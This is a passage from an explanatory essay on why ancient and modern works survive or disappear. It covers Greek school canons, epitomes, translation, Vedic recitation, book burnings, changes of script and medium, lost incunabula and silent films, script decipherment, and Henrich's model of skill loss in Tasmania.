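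By about AD 200, most Greek schools seem to have settled on seven plays by Aeschylus, seven by Sophocles and ten by Euripides, all of which survive. No ancient list of these plays exists. Scholars infer the selection because medieval manuscripts usually give the plays in the same order and with explanatory notes, and because papyri of other tragedies suddenly become scarce after the second century. A few scholars date the selection as late as the fifth century.

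Nine more plays by Euripides survive by accident. Their Greek titles begin with epsilon, eta, iota or kappa, which are close together in the alphabet, and the manuscripts include no notes on them. They seem to come from a complete edition in alphabetical order. In 1935 the classicist Bruno Snell proposed that the edition's owners had kept the rolls in cases of five and that a copyist came across two cases. Those would have held ten plays, but one, *Hecuba*, was already in the school selection, which leaves nine. *Ancora sul Fortleben di Euripide*, a study of how these plays were transmitted, also considers the physical conditions that may have separated them from the full edition. History Today's *Euripides' Lost Plays* traces all nine to a single volume.

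This accident allows a rare test of how the schools chose. Marx (2022), in *How Canonization Transformed Greek Tragedy*, compared the endings of the school plays and the alphabetical plays. Eight of the ten school plays end unhappily, but only one of the eight alphabetical tragedies does. (The ninth alphabetical play, *Cyclops*, is a satyr play.) If endings had nothing to do with the choice, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise less than 1% of the time.

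The alphabetical plays aren't a perfect random sample, since two plays about Heracles or Iphigenia end up side by side. But Marx also looked at about 30 lost plays by Euripides whose endings scholars can work out from fragments, and only about 30% end badly. The school selection therefore gives a misleading picture of his work. It has also influenced the modern idea of tragedy. August Wilhelm Schlegel and Nietzsche thought Euripides had ruined the form, partly because so many of his surviving plays end happily, whereas Aristotle had called him the most tragic of the poets.

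Marx suspects that teachers preferred plays in which fate destroys people because of Stoicism, a philosophy centred on fate that was most influential around AD 200. The timing fits, but there is little other evidence. Finglass found that the ten Euripides plays taught in schools were already the ones that earlier Greek authors quoted most and that appear most often on earlier papyri, so teachers may have adopted the public's favourites. Too few papyri of Aeschylus and Sophocles survive to check whether the same was true of their plays.

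Netz (2025) argues in *A Less Problematic Canon* that canons come from deep social and poetic forces rather than being invented by gatekeepers. The evidence from Euripides mostly supports him on who was chosen, but it also shows how much a school list can harm the works it leaves out. Before the selection, a less popular play had fewer copies than *Medea*, but afterwards it had almost no chance of being copied again.

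### Summaries and newer handbooks

A new book can remove the reason to copy an old one. *The disappearance of ancient books*, an article on the history website Livius, calls the publication of new texts the greatest danger that older ones faced. Once Livy had written his history of Rome, for example, few people needed the earlier one by Valerius Antias. The article adds that the Church rarely had to destroy the books it disliked, because they disappeared anyway if nobody paid for new copies.

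Most of Livy's history was also later lost. He wrote 142 books, each about the length of a roll, and 35 survive, but there are short summaries of 140. Pompeius Trogus's 44-book history of the world outside Rome is lost, but an abridgement by a writer called Justin survives in more than 200 medieval manuscripts.

It is harder to show that the summaries caused the losses. Very long works were expensive to copy, so they may have been disappearing anyway, and the summaries may have preserved some of their content. In the tenth century, the Byzantine emperor Constantine VII sponsored a huge collection of extracts from historians. Kaldellis finds that the Greek historians available by then were largely the ones available now, so the extracts can't have displaced many of the historians whose works are lost.

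Replacement is a better explanation in technical subjects, where a newer book can serve every purpose of an older one. Several Greek mathematicians wrote a textbook called *Elements* before Euclid, and none of theirs survives. Ptolemy's *Almagest*, from the second century AD, became the standard work on astronomy, and nearly everything by his predecessor Hipparchus disappeared. The only book by Hipparchus to survive complete is a commentary on a popular poem about the stars. In 2022 Gysembergh and two colleagues published what appear to be parts of Hipparchus's lost star catalogue, found in a palimpsest.

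Roman law is the clearest example, because the government enforced the replacement. In 530 the emperor Justinian ordered a commission to condense the writings of the Roman jurists. By his own figures, it reduced nearly 2,000 books and three million lines to 150,000 lines, or 5%. The result, the *Digest*, became law in 533, and Justinian forbade lawyers to cite the originals, almost all of which vanished. The only one that survives nearly complete is a second-century textbook by Gaius, which the historian Barthold Niebuhr found in Verona in 1816 under a copy of Saint Jerome's letters. The *Digest* itself was almost lost in western Europe, where nearly all later copies descend from one sixth-century manuscript, now in Florence.

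### Translation

Translation gave a second set of copies to some medieval romances and to much Greek science and medicine. Galen, the leading medical writer of antiquity, is one example. In the sixth century, the physician Sergius of Reshaina translated many of Galen's works into Syriac, the language of many Christians in Syria and Mesopotamia. In ninth-century Baghdad, where rich patrons paid for translations, Hunayn ibn Ishaq and his colleagues translated far more of them into Syriac and Arabic.

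Hunayn listed 129 works by Galen and noted who had translated each one. Where he could, he collected and compared several Greek manuscripts before translating, so his versions are sometimes useful for correcting the Greek text. He searched for one treatise, *On Demonstration*, in Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt, and found only about half of it, in Damascus. Only fragments survive today.

From the late eleventh century, translators in Italy and Spain turned Arabic books into Latin. Several Greek works now depend on one of these later languages:

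| Work | In Greek | In translation only | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollonius, *Conics* (8 books) | Books 1–4 | Books 5–7, in Arabic | Book 8 |
| Diophantus, *Arithmetica* (13 books) | 6 books | 4 books, in Arabic | 3 books |
| Galen, *On Anatomical Procedures* (15 books) | Books 1–8 and part of 9 | The rest, in Arabic | None |
| Ptolemy, *Optics* (5 books) | None | Most of books 2–5, in Latin | Book 1 and the end of book 5 |

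The *Optics* came closest to being lost. It survives only in a Latin translation that a scholar in Sicily made from the Arabic in the twelfth century. Both the Greek original and the Arabic version have since disappeared.

Translation protects a work most when the copies in each language face different dangers. If a work has a 50% chance of surviving in Greek and an independent 50% chance in Arabic, it has a 75% chance of surviving in at least one of them. Baghdad and Constantinople had different rulers, religions and schools, so the survival of copies in one city was fairly independent of their survival in the other. Translation helps less when the new language replaces the old one among the same readers. Most of the Syriac versions of Galen are lost, largely because doctors in the region came to use the Arabic ones.

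Translation saved less of Greek literature than popular accounts claim. The Tales of Times Forgotten blog post *If You Like Ancient Greek Texts, Thank the Byzantines for Preserving Them* (2020) points out that the vast majority of surviving Greek texts reached us in Greek manuscripts, through Byzantium. Patrons of translation in Baghdad wanted works on medicine, mathematics, astronomy and philosophy, and had little interest in Greek plays. Their translators were also limited to copies that still existed in the ninth century.

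### Keeping the exact words

Some communities treat preserving the exact wording of a text as a religious duty. In India, Brahmin families have passed down the Rigveda, a collection of 1,028 Sanskrit hymns, orally since well before 1000 BC. The oldest surviving manuscripts are about two thousand years younger than the hymns.

Students first learn a verse as continuous speech and then word by word. Advanced students go on to recite it in patterns that repeat and reverse the words. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are four words in a row, the main patterns begin like this:

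| Pattern | Order of the words | Times each word occurs |
|---|---|---|
| *Krama* | ab, bc, cd | 2 |
| *Jata* | ab ba ab, bc cb bc | 6 |
| *Ghana* | ab ba abc cba abc, bc cb bcd dcb bcd | 13 |

(The counts are for words away from the beginning and end of a verse.)

The repetition exposes mistakes, because a reciter who slips on a word in *ghana* says it correctly up to twelve other times within a few seconds. Swapping two words breaks the chain, because the second word of each pair has to begin the next pair. Sanskrit also makes the recitation harder to fake, because the end of a word changes with the sound that follows it. For instance, *tat* ("that") becomes *tac* before *ca* ("and"). Reversing the words creates new combinations, which a reciter can't get right without knowing each word's separate form.

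The patterns can't catch an error that a student learned from the start, because it would fit every repetition. The tradition relies on other people to catch such errors. Students recite with their teachers and with one another, and schools in distant parts of India can compare their versions. These versions agree almost completely, which is the best evidence that the text has barely changed since it took its present form. It had changed a little before then, as some lines have too few syllables for their metre unless scholars restore an older pronunciation.

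Preserving a text's exact wording does not guarantee that people will still understand it. By about the fifth century BC, the scholar Yaska was answering a critic who thought the Vedic hymns had no meaning. Oral transmission also works only while families keep training reciters. According to UNESCO, there were once more than a thousand branches of Vedic recitation, and thirteen survive today.

Egyptian priests also took much more care over some texts than others. Agut-Labordère (2022) explains in *Inserting or Ruminating* that they tried to transmit rituals and spells intact, because they believed the words came from the gods and that a mistake would spoil the effect. They freely rewrote stories, though in the first two centuries AD they seem to have settled on a fixed wording for many of these too, in Demotic, a late form of Egyptian writing. Demotic literature still disappeared along with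 the temples, which were already growing poorer under Roman rule.

### How much did fires and book burnings destroy?

In 213 BC, Li Si, chief minister to China's First Emperor, ordered people to hand over the *Odes*, the *Documents*, the writings of the philosophers and the histories of the states that Qin had conquered for burning. He exempted books on medicine, divination and farming, and let scholars at court keep their copies of the rest. In 206 BC, a rebel army burned the palaces in the capital, probably with many of those official copies inside.

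Nearly all of this comes from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later under the dynasty that replaced the Qin and had good reason to make the Qin look bad. But his explanation of what survived is convincing. He says the *Odes* and the *Documents* reappeared because many households had copies, while the histories of the other states vanished because only official archives had held them. Even the works that reappeared had losses. A scholar called Fu Sheng hid a copy of the *Documents* in a wall and recovered only 29 sections after the wars.

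Ordinary neglect later did at least as much damage. The historian Derk Bodde pointed out that 524 (77%) of the 677 works in a catalogue of the Han imperial library, from around the end of the first century BC, no longer exist. All of them had either survived the Qin or been written since.

In 1562 the Spanish friar Diego de Landa burned a large number of Maya books at Maní, in Yucatán, and other missionaries burned more elsewhere. Four Maya books survive, three of them in Europe, and nobody knows how many there once were. The burnings were so effective partly because Maya books were made of bark paper, which rots in a damp climate, so priests had to recopy them regularly. The Spanish also suppressed the priests' religion, so nobody could replace the burned books.

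The size of the library at Alexandria is uncertain. Ancient writers give figures from 40,000 to 700,000 rolls, and the papyrologist Roger Bagnall has argued that the high ones are impossible. In 48 BC, Julius Caesar's troops started a fire in the harbour that may have destroyed some of the books, but scholars continued to work in the city for centuries.

The Library of Alexandria's decline would have hurt obscure works most, since some of them may have existed almost nowhere else. The physician Galen tells a story, perhaps untrue, that King Ptolemy III borrowed the official Athenian copies of Aeschylus, Sophocles and Euripides, kept them, and forfeited his large deposit. If the story is true, Alexandria once owned the best set of their plays in the world. Yet the 24 plays taught in schools survived without that set, because teachers all over the Greek world had copies.

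In AD 192, a fire in Rome destroyed a storehouse where Galen kept much of his library, including works of his own. He had ordered duplicates for his house in Campania, but they were still in Rome when the fire came. Works survived if friends elsewhere already had copies. He had to rewrite the opening books of one work because no friend in Rome had a copy.

The Yongle Encyclopedia shows how even a huge work can be mostly lost when few copies exist. In 1408 Chinese scholars finished copying thousands of works, whole or in long extracts, into 11,095 volumes for the emperor. Printing it would have cost too much, so it existed as one manuscript. After a palace fire in 1557, the court had a second copy made. The first later disappeared, and nobody knows how. Officials and others stole from the second for generations, and by the 1890s only about 800 volumes were left. Many of those burned or went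 missing in 1900, during fighting around the Beijing library that held them. A little over 400 volumes survive today, less than 4% of the set.

In the 1770s and 1780s, editors working for a later emperor had already copied 385 otherwise lost works from the encyclopedia into a new collection, the *Siku Quanshu*. As part of the same project, officials sought out and destroyed perhaps 3,000 titles they judged hostile to the dynasty. This time the court made seven manuscript sets of the collection and placed them in seven libraries, four in the north and three in the south. Wars in the nineteenth century destroyed three sets and damaged a fourth, which local scholars repaired by copying from others. The other three remain largely intact.

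## What is lost when a medium or a script is replaced?

Keeping copies in several cities protects a work from fire and war, but a change of medium affects every copy at once. When readers take up a new kind of book, somebody has to pay to transfer each work to it. The works that nobody transfers stay on the old carriers, which fewer people use each year and nobody has much reason to repair. A change of script has a similar effect, because old books in perfect condition become useless once people stop learning to read them. (Computer file formats raise the same problem on a much shorter timescale.)

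Losses compound over successive changes of medium or script. If three changes in a row each carry over half the works, 12.5% remain at the end (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). This assumes that every work has the same chance each time, which is unlikely, since the books that teachers wanted in one century were often the ones they wanted in the next. Suppose instead that half the works are school favourites with a 90% chance of surviving each change, and the rest have a 10% chance. The first change still carries over half the works, but after three, 36.5% remain, and 729 of every 730 survivors are favourites. More works survive when people select them by the same taste each time, but the surviving works are much more alike.

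### From roll to codex

Until the second century AD, Greek and Roman readers used papyrus rolls for literature. By the fourth, they had mostly changed to the codex, a book with pages. In *Scribes and Scholars*, a history of how Greek and Latin literature survived, Reynolds and Wilson call this change "the first major bottle-neck" that the literature had to pass through.

The change started slowly. In the 80s AD, the Roman poet Martial advertised pocket editions on parchment pages and named the shop that sold them, but they didn't catch on. Christians were the first to adopt the codex widely. They used it for all their biblical texts in the second century, when codices of other literature were still rare.

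A codex was easier to carry and consult than a roll, and it may have cost less. It also held the contents of several rolls, so an owner could collect an author's best works in one volume, but someone had to choose which works to include. If some rolls of a very long work were missing when a scribe copied it into a codex, those books might be lost permanently. Books 1–10 and 21–45 of Livy's history survive, which suggests that the rest was lost a volume at a time.

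Reynolds and Wilson think the losses are hard to assess and give no figure for them. The codex also spread at about the time Greek schools were settling on their short list of tragedies, so it may mainly have made permanent a choice teachers were already making.

The move from papyrus to parchment was a separate change, since scribes could make a codex from either. Galen mentions papyrus rolls up to 300 years old, though Reynolds and Wilson think most did not last that long. Parchment lasts much longer, and Italian libraries still hold several parchment copies of Virgil from late antiquity. A work on parchment could therefore survive a few centuries in which nobody copied it, and western Europe was about to go through such a period.

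Some of the people who looked after these books left notes recording that somebody had checked the text. About 27 such notes or sets of notes survive in non-religious Latin works. Members of two related aristocratic families corrected Livy, partly at a villa in Sicily. A young army officer corrected the poems of Persius while serving in Barcelona and Toulouse, and admitted that he had no second copy to check against. Reynolds and Wilson doubt that this proofreading did much to save classical literature, but the notes show that many of the books belonged to rich families before monasteries and cathedrals acquired them.

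### The ninth-century change of Greek script

Greek scribes wrote books in majuscule, a script of large separate letters that was slow to write and used a lot of parchment. After the Arabs conquered Egypt in 641, papyrus became harder to get in Byzantium, so wasting parchment mattered more. Scribes eventually adapted the quick, compact handwriting that officials used for letters and accounts into a book script called minuscule. The earliest dated book in minuscule is a copy of the Gospels from 835, though Reynolds and Wilson think scribes adopted the script at least fifty years earlier. By the end of the tenth century, scribes used majuscule only for a few church books.

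Byzantine scholars copied the old books into the new minuscule script. The text of almost every Greek author now depends on one or more minuscule books from the ninth century or soon after. *The invention of the Greek Byzantine minuscule against traditional Hellenic uncials* slightly overstates the consequence when it says that whatever scribes didn't transfer was forgotten or disappeared for good. Papyri, a few old majuscule books and the erased leaves of Menander preserve Greek texts that have no minuscule copies, and some of Galen survives in Arabic, but these are a small part of what we have.

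Many scholars also assume that scribes copied each work from majuscule into minuscule only once. On this hypothesis, the scribe discarded the old majuscule book, and all later copies descend from the new one. The French scholar Alphonse Dain called this kind of copying *metacharakterismos*. The evidence for a single copying is shared mistakes. For example, the majuscule letters Α, Δ and Λ are easy to confuse. If every surviving manuscript of a work has the same mistake of this kind, the simplest explanation is that one scribe misread one old book. Latin scribes also had to transfer texts between scripts, and *Archetype of Beowulf* describes how scholars have used repeated errors to identify the script of a lost ancestor.

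Reynolds and Wilson give two reasons to find the hypothesis plausible. Copying from an unfamiliar script was a chore that nobody would want to repeat, and many works may have had only one copy left by then. But they caution that this doesn't amount to proof, and they give several counterexamples:

- One manuscript of Plato, now in Vienna, has such different mistakes from the others that it probably descends from a second majuscule book.
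- Some distinctive wording in the early Armenian translation of Plato also appears in a small group of Greek manuscripts but not in the rest. The same is true of the Arabic version of Aristotle's *Poetics* and a Syriac translation of Gregory of Nyssa. More than one version of the Greek must therefore have come through the change.
- Manuscripts of the Euripides plays taught in schools don't fall into clear families, because teachers kept comparing their copies and adding alternative wordings. Either several old books made the change, or one did and readers then wrote variants from the others in its margins.

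Most of these authors were widely read. The hypothesis could still be right for obscure works, which are the ones that would have had a single copy left.

The best evidence of which books still existed in the ninth century comes from Photius, later patriarch of Constantinople. Perhaps around 855, before leaving on a diplomatic mission, he wrote his brother summaries of the books he had read. He discusses 33 historians, and about 20 of the histories (about 60%) are now lost. However, Photius left out standard works that his brother already knew, so his list favours rarer ones.

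The change of script can't explain all of those losses either. Photius read the historians Eunapius and Malchus, and a century later Constantine VII's assistants were still taking extracts from both. Their histories disappeared after the main period of transfer.

### Early printed books

Printing began another transfer of texts, from manuscript to print, in the 1450s. *The Gutenberg Galaxy's Dark Matter* (Eisermann 2016) describes a German cleric, Wilhelm von Velde, who tried several times to get his writings printed. The bishop of Worms liked his seven-book work on the history and spirituality of Christendom enough to have a copy made for the press, but no printed edition has been found. That work survives in manuscript, but almost everything else he wrote is lost.

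Printing a manuscript could make it expendable. The work of the Roman historian Velleius Paterculus survived the Middle Ages in one manuscript at Murbach, in Alsace. The scholar Beatus Rhenanus published the text in 1520, and the manuscript later disappeared.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many works in manuscript never reached print. The available figures are for printed editions that have since disappeared. In *Lost Incunable Editions*, Green and McIntyre (2016) counted the surviving copies of each of about 29,000 known fifteenth-century editions. As with the medieval romances, if many editions survive in a single copy, many others probably survive in none. Green and McIntyre fitted a curve, the negative binomial distribution, to the number of editions with one copy, two copies and so on, and used it to estimate the number with zero. The curve allows for copies that survived or disappeared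 together because they were in the same library or because owners followed one another in throwing out an unfashionable book.

The answer depends on whether the same curve shape should fit every size of book. Printers folded each sheet once for a folio, twice for a quarto and three times for an octavo. A broadside was a single unfolded sheet.

| Format | Known editions | Known from one copy | Estimated loss, same curve for all | Estimated loss, separate curves |
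|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folio | 7,927 | 6% | 15% | 8% |
| Quarto | 13,312 | 23% | 29% | 50% |
| Octavo | 5,092 | 45% | 40% | 91% |
| Broadside | 2,356 | 60% | 60% | No usable estimate |
| All | 28,687 | 24% | 31% | 62%, without broadsides |

Green and McIntyre lean toward the separate curves, because people treated a large law book very differently from a small prayer book. They are cautious about the octavos, for which the plausible range runs from 80% to 99%. Format matters more than page count. Thicker books usually survived better, but doubling the pages of a quarto doesn't make it as likely to survive as a folio.

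Contemporary records differ on how many early printed editions have been lost. Scholars can identify all but 5–10% of the titles in German printers' advertisements. The account book of the Ripoli press, in a Florentine convent, suggests much higher losses. Of the editions it records for 1477, five survive and thirteen don't, and about half of those from 1476 to 1484 are missing. The two kinds of record are compatible because, as Eisermann explains, the Ripoli press relied heavily on broadsides and other throwaway items, and its substantial books survive fairly well.

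A work can survive even when every copy of one edition is lost. Sweynheym and Pannartz printed 300 copies of Donatus's Latin grammar for schoolboys, and all of them have disappeared, probably because pupils wore them out, but the grammar survives in many other copies. For substantial books, the share of works lost is therefore probably much lower than the share of editions lost.

### Silent film

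Hollywood changed from silent film to sound in about two years, and the losses are unusually well documented. *The Survival of American Silent Feature Films* (Pierce, 2013), a study for the Library of Congress, found that American producers released 10,919 silent features. Only 14% survive complete in their original 35-millimetre version. Another 11% are complete, but only in foreign versions or on smaller film with a poorer picture. Another 5% are incomplete, and the other 70% are believed lost.

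Winning a prize didn't guarantee a film's survival. Emil Jannings won the first Academy Award for best actor partly for *The Way of All Flesh* (1927). The Academy could still show the film in a series of screenings in 1947, but only a short excerpt is known to survive today. The Academy couldn't find prints of five other films from its first year of awards for that series, but all five have since turned up.

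Silent films were lost only partly because their cellulose nitrate stock decays and burns easily. Studios used the same material for sound films in the 1930s and 1940s, and nearly all of those survive. Television gave them new commercial value in the 1950s, so their owners made fresh copies while the negatives were still good. Silent films had no such market. They were also older, so the comparison is imperfect, but MGM's record supports the view that copying made a difference. Around 1960, the studio began copying every film left in its vaults, and 68% of the silent films it produced after its founding in 1924 survive, the highest rate of any studio.

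Other studios stored their old films and destroyed them when they began to decay. About 1,700 of the surviving silent features were major-studio films, but only 531 of these were preserved by the studios or reached archives directly from them. The others came from sources such as private collectors and foreign archives. Of all surviving silent features, 886 were found abroad, with the largest group in the Czech national film archive. Expired copyrights also helped films survive, because anyone could then make and sell copies.

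### How scripts lost their readers

Egyptian, cuneiform and Linear B texts survived in large numbers after the last people who could read them had died. Each script had come to depend on a small group of specialists in one kind of institution.

In Roman Egypt, people gradually stopped using the old scripts outside the temples. Egyptian Christians wrote the same language in Greek letters with a few extra signs, a script called Coptic. The last dated inscription in hieroglyphs is from AD 394 and the last in Demotic is from 452, both at the temple of Philae, in the far south.

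In Mesopotamia, people increasingly spoke Aramaic and wrote it in an alphabet of 22 letters, while cuneiform required hundreds of signs. Babylonian temples still trained some scholars to use cuneiform, mainly for astronomy. The latest datable tablets are from the 70s AD.

Linear B disappeared more suddenly. Clerks used it to keep accounts in the palaces of Crete and mainland Greece. When the last palaces burned down, around 1200 BC, nobody needed the clerks, and Greece seems to have gone without writing for about four hundred years.

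### What made decipherment possible

Three things help scholars decipher a lost script: a parallel text in a language they can read, knowledge of the language the script records or a related one, and plenty of surviving writing in the script.

Scholars deciphering Egyptian had a translation, recognisable names and a known later form of the language. The Rosetta Stone, which French soldiers found in 1799, has the same decree in hieroglyphs, Demotic and Greek. Scholars first matched royal names such as Ptolemy, which sound much the same in any language. Jean-François Champollion, who announced his breakthrough in 1822, also knew Coptic, the later form of Egyptian, so he could recognise many of the words he sounded out.

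Cuneiform took longer to decipher because it was a family of scripts for several languages. In 1802 the German schoolteacher Georg Grotefend studied short inscriptions in Old Persian, written in a simple kind of cuneiform. He guessed that they followed a formula giving a king's name, titles and father's name, and matched the pattern to the Persian kings known from Greek historians. Later scholars used a long inscription on a cliff at Behistun, in Iran, with the same text in Old Persian, Elamite and Babylonian. Babylonian turned out to be related to Hebrew and Arabic.

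Many people doubted the results, so in 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society in London arranged a test. Four scholars independently translated a newly copied Assyrian inscription, and their versions agreed closely.

Linear B had no parallel text. Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, noticed groups of words that began alike but ended differently, as in a language with grammatical cases. Michael Ventris, an architect, extended this method by working out which signs seemed to share a consonant or a vowel. He then guessed that some words on the tablets from Knossos were names of Cretan towns. The resulting sound values produced Greek words elsewhere, which he hadn't expected. He announced the finding on BBC radio on 1 July 1952.

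A newly found tablet, which had played no part in the decipherment, soon confirmed it. The archaeologist Carl Blegen tried Ventris's sign values on the tablet and read *ti-ri-po-de* ("tripods") beside drawings of three-legged cauldrons. But Judson points out in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that Ventris had values for only about two thirds of the signs when he spoke on the radio, and that the values of nearly a sixth are still uncertain or unknown.

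### Why Linear A still resists

The Minoans of Crete used Linear A from about 1800 to 1450 BC, and Linear B developed from it. The two scripts share about 60 signs, so scholars can guess how most Linear A words sounded. One reader commenting on Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026) therefore objects to calling Linear A undeciphered. The main obstacle to understanding the texts is their language, which has no confirmed relatives.

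Linear A also has no parallel text, and little of it survives. The surviving corpus is about 7,500 characters, roughly the length of a three-page letter, according to an article from The Conversation republished by Stuff. Many of the texts are inventories, which contain little grammar. Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* includes a warning that nobody can prove or disprove a proposed reading with too little text.

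This makes the latest claim about Linear A hard to judge. In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed that the script records an extinct Semitic language related to Hebrew. He began by guessing that one word in a prayer formula came from a root meaning "to dwell". He used AI-built programs to organise the texts, compared them with Semitic inscriptions himself, and arrived at values for 40 signs and a list of 408 words. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), whose writer knows Di Mino, reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. Cyrus Gordon had also argued in 1957 that the language was Semitic, but he persuaded few specialists.

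Di Mino could be right, but someone who can choose 40 sound values and 408 meanings can fit 7,500 characters in a great many ways. The claim needs a test like Blegen's, in which the proposed values make sense of a text that wasn't used to choose them.

Minoan was still a lost language in December 2026, when Altuntaş (2026) reported in Arkeonews on another attempt to recover more of it. Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne assigned experimental sound values to all 45 signs on the Phaistos Disk, a unique inscribed clay disc from Crete, and found that its text could closely resemble Linear A in structure. If he is right, the disk adds a little to the surviving Minoan text, but the meaning of its words is still unknown.

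A few new texts greatly helped the decipherment of Linear Elamite, a script from ancient Iran. According to National Geographic's *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world*, researchers made little progress for decades because they had only about 40 inscriptions. The French archaeologist François Desset then turned to a group of inscribed silver beakers, which included the names of rulers already known from cuneiform texts. Those texts had also preserved the Elamite language. A France 24 report from April 2026, quoted in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear Elamite, part 2* (2026), says some people now compare Desset to Champollion, though some specialists dispute parts of his decipherment.

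### Why clay lasts

Linear A texts are probably scarce because of the medium they were written on. TheCollector's *5 Ancient Scripts That Have Yet To Be Deciphered* lists clay, pottery, stone and metal among the surviving materials, and nothing perishable. But small lumps of clay from Minoan sites bear the imprint of the folded documents they once sealed, which were probably thin leather. Any letters, contracts or stories that the Minoans wrote on leather have rotted, leaving mostly accounts and short religious formulas.

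Texts on clay can survive without being recopied. Mycenaean clerks didn't fire their tablets and seem to have kept them for only about a year, but the fires that destroyed the palaces baked the tablets hard. The same fires would have burned any papyrus. In 612 BC, enemies of Assyria sacked and burned Nineveh, where King Ashurbanipal had assembled a great library. More than 30,000 tablets and fragments survived in the ruins, including much of the *Epic of Gilgamesh*. Nobody could read the epic for well over a thousand years, but it survived without scribes, teachers or patrons.

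Clay also preserves things that nobody would have paid to copy. In a broadcast quoted by Judson, Ventris's examples from the tablets include a goatherd, lists of wheels, and three waitresses "whose mother was a slave and whose father was a smith". Such records avoid the bias of a school canon, but they cover only what people chose to write on clay.

In Mesopotamia, the new medium was much less durable than the old one. For centuries, scribes wrote Aramaic, mainly on leather and papyrus, alongside cuneiform on clay. Assyrian palace carvings show two scribes working side by side, one with a tablet or writing board and the other with a scroll. Hundreds of thousands of clay tablets survive from Mesopotamia, but almost none of the scrolls do.

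## Why do practical skills disappear, and can written records restore them?

A skill lasts only as long as people practise and teach it, while a clay tablet can preserve a text for thousands of years with nobody looking after it. Skills disappear when their last practitioners die without passing them on, or when nobody needs them any more. Some anthropologists think that small, isolated populations also lose difficult skills because they have too few good practitioners to learn from. Experiments give this idea some support, but its most famous example, Tasmania, is weak evidence. Written records rarely restore a lost skill by themselves. In most well-documented recoveries, people also had to experiment, sometimes because the old instructions left out something the original makers had never noticed.

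Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have not written down or cannot fully write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A skill may go unwritten for several reasons. A cook may leave out a step because every cook knows it or because it is a trade secret. A cyclist can't explain how to balance well enough to teach a reader to ride. Workers may also depend on something they are unaware of, such as an impurity in a raw material.

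### Henrich's model of skill loss

The best-known explanation of how a whole population can lose a skill comes from the anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. He imagines *N* people learning a skill, such as making nets, by copying the best net-maker they know. Most of them do worse than the expert, typically by an amount α. But their results vary, and β measures how much. Now and then, through luck or experiment, a learner does better than the expert, and the next generation copies that person instead. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

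−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss in copying, and the second is the gain from having many people to choose from. The best of *N* people is on average β × ln *N* better than the average person, so copying the best gives learners a head start. The natural logarithm, ln *N*, grows slowly, so doubling the population adds only about 0.7β. The constant 0.577 appears because Henrich modeled learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve whose average is slightly above its most common value.

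Variation among learners is helpful in this model. If everyone made the same mistakes, nobody would ever surpass the expert.

Skill improves only if the gain is larger than the loss, which requires:

*N* > e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. The table shows how many learners it takes to sustain skills of different difficulty, and what happens if the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800. The changes are per generation, in units of β.

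| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| 7 | about 620 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

The same fall in population only slows improvement in the easier skills, but a skill with a difficulty of 8 stops improving and starts to decline. In Henrich's account, the decline ends when people settle for something easier to copy, such as a plain spear instead of a barbed one.

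*N* is the number of people who share what they know, and it can be much larger than a single village or band if neighbouring groups often meet. A population that loses contact with its neighbours can therefore lose skills even if no one dies.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Rising water cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and its people had no known contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived. By then they used only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more.

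Archaeologists have found signs of decline in Tasmania. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from sites all over the island at around the same time, and early European visitors reported that the Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer. Henrich thinks his model predicts this, since simple skills can keep improving while harder ones decay. From an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, he puts the number of learners for a typical skill at 800 to 1,000, because men and women did different work and children don't count as people to copy.

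He also argues that drift, or loss by chance alone, can't explain the pattern. Chance would remove simple skills as readily as complex ones, and over several thousand years somebody should have reinvented a useful tool. In his model, people can reinvent the tool many times, but it disappears each time because too few others can copy it well.

Other researchers have suggested that the Tasmanians gave up skills for good reasons. They might have stopped fishing, for example, because seals were a better source of food. Henrich replies that people in similar places behaved differently. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania and also has seals, birds and shellfish. Its people fished with lines, spears and nets, and made bone-tipped arrows in a process with 14 steps and seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch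 with larger groups to the north.

### Objections to the Tasmanian case

*Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read 2017, a comment first printed in 2006) argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. Read thinks people usually lose a skill because they change how they get food or adopt a different technology, and that a shortage of experts has little to do with it.

The archaeological objection is stronger. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) report in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only type of tool the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A bone point is easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they gave up bone points, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If a shortage of experts had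 been the cause, these should have disappeared first.

The Tasmanians may never have had much of the rest of what is on Henrich's list, and he himself writes that they had "likely lost, or never developed" these things. Even the fishing is uncertain, because one archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that this wouldn't explain why seal bones continue after fish bones stop, and that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. But without fishing, the only firm evidence of loss is for one simple tool.

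Vaesen and colleagues also question the model. A population with fewer gifted learners could make up for it by practising more. If a community's net-makers got worse and it caught 90 fish a day instead of 100, it might accept the smaller catch or trade with its neighbours rather than give up nets. The point about practice also suggests that people who leave a task to AI could lose the skill, however many of them there are.

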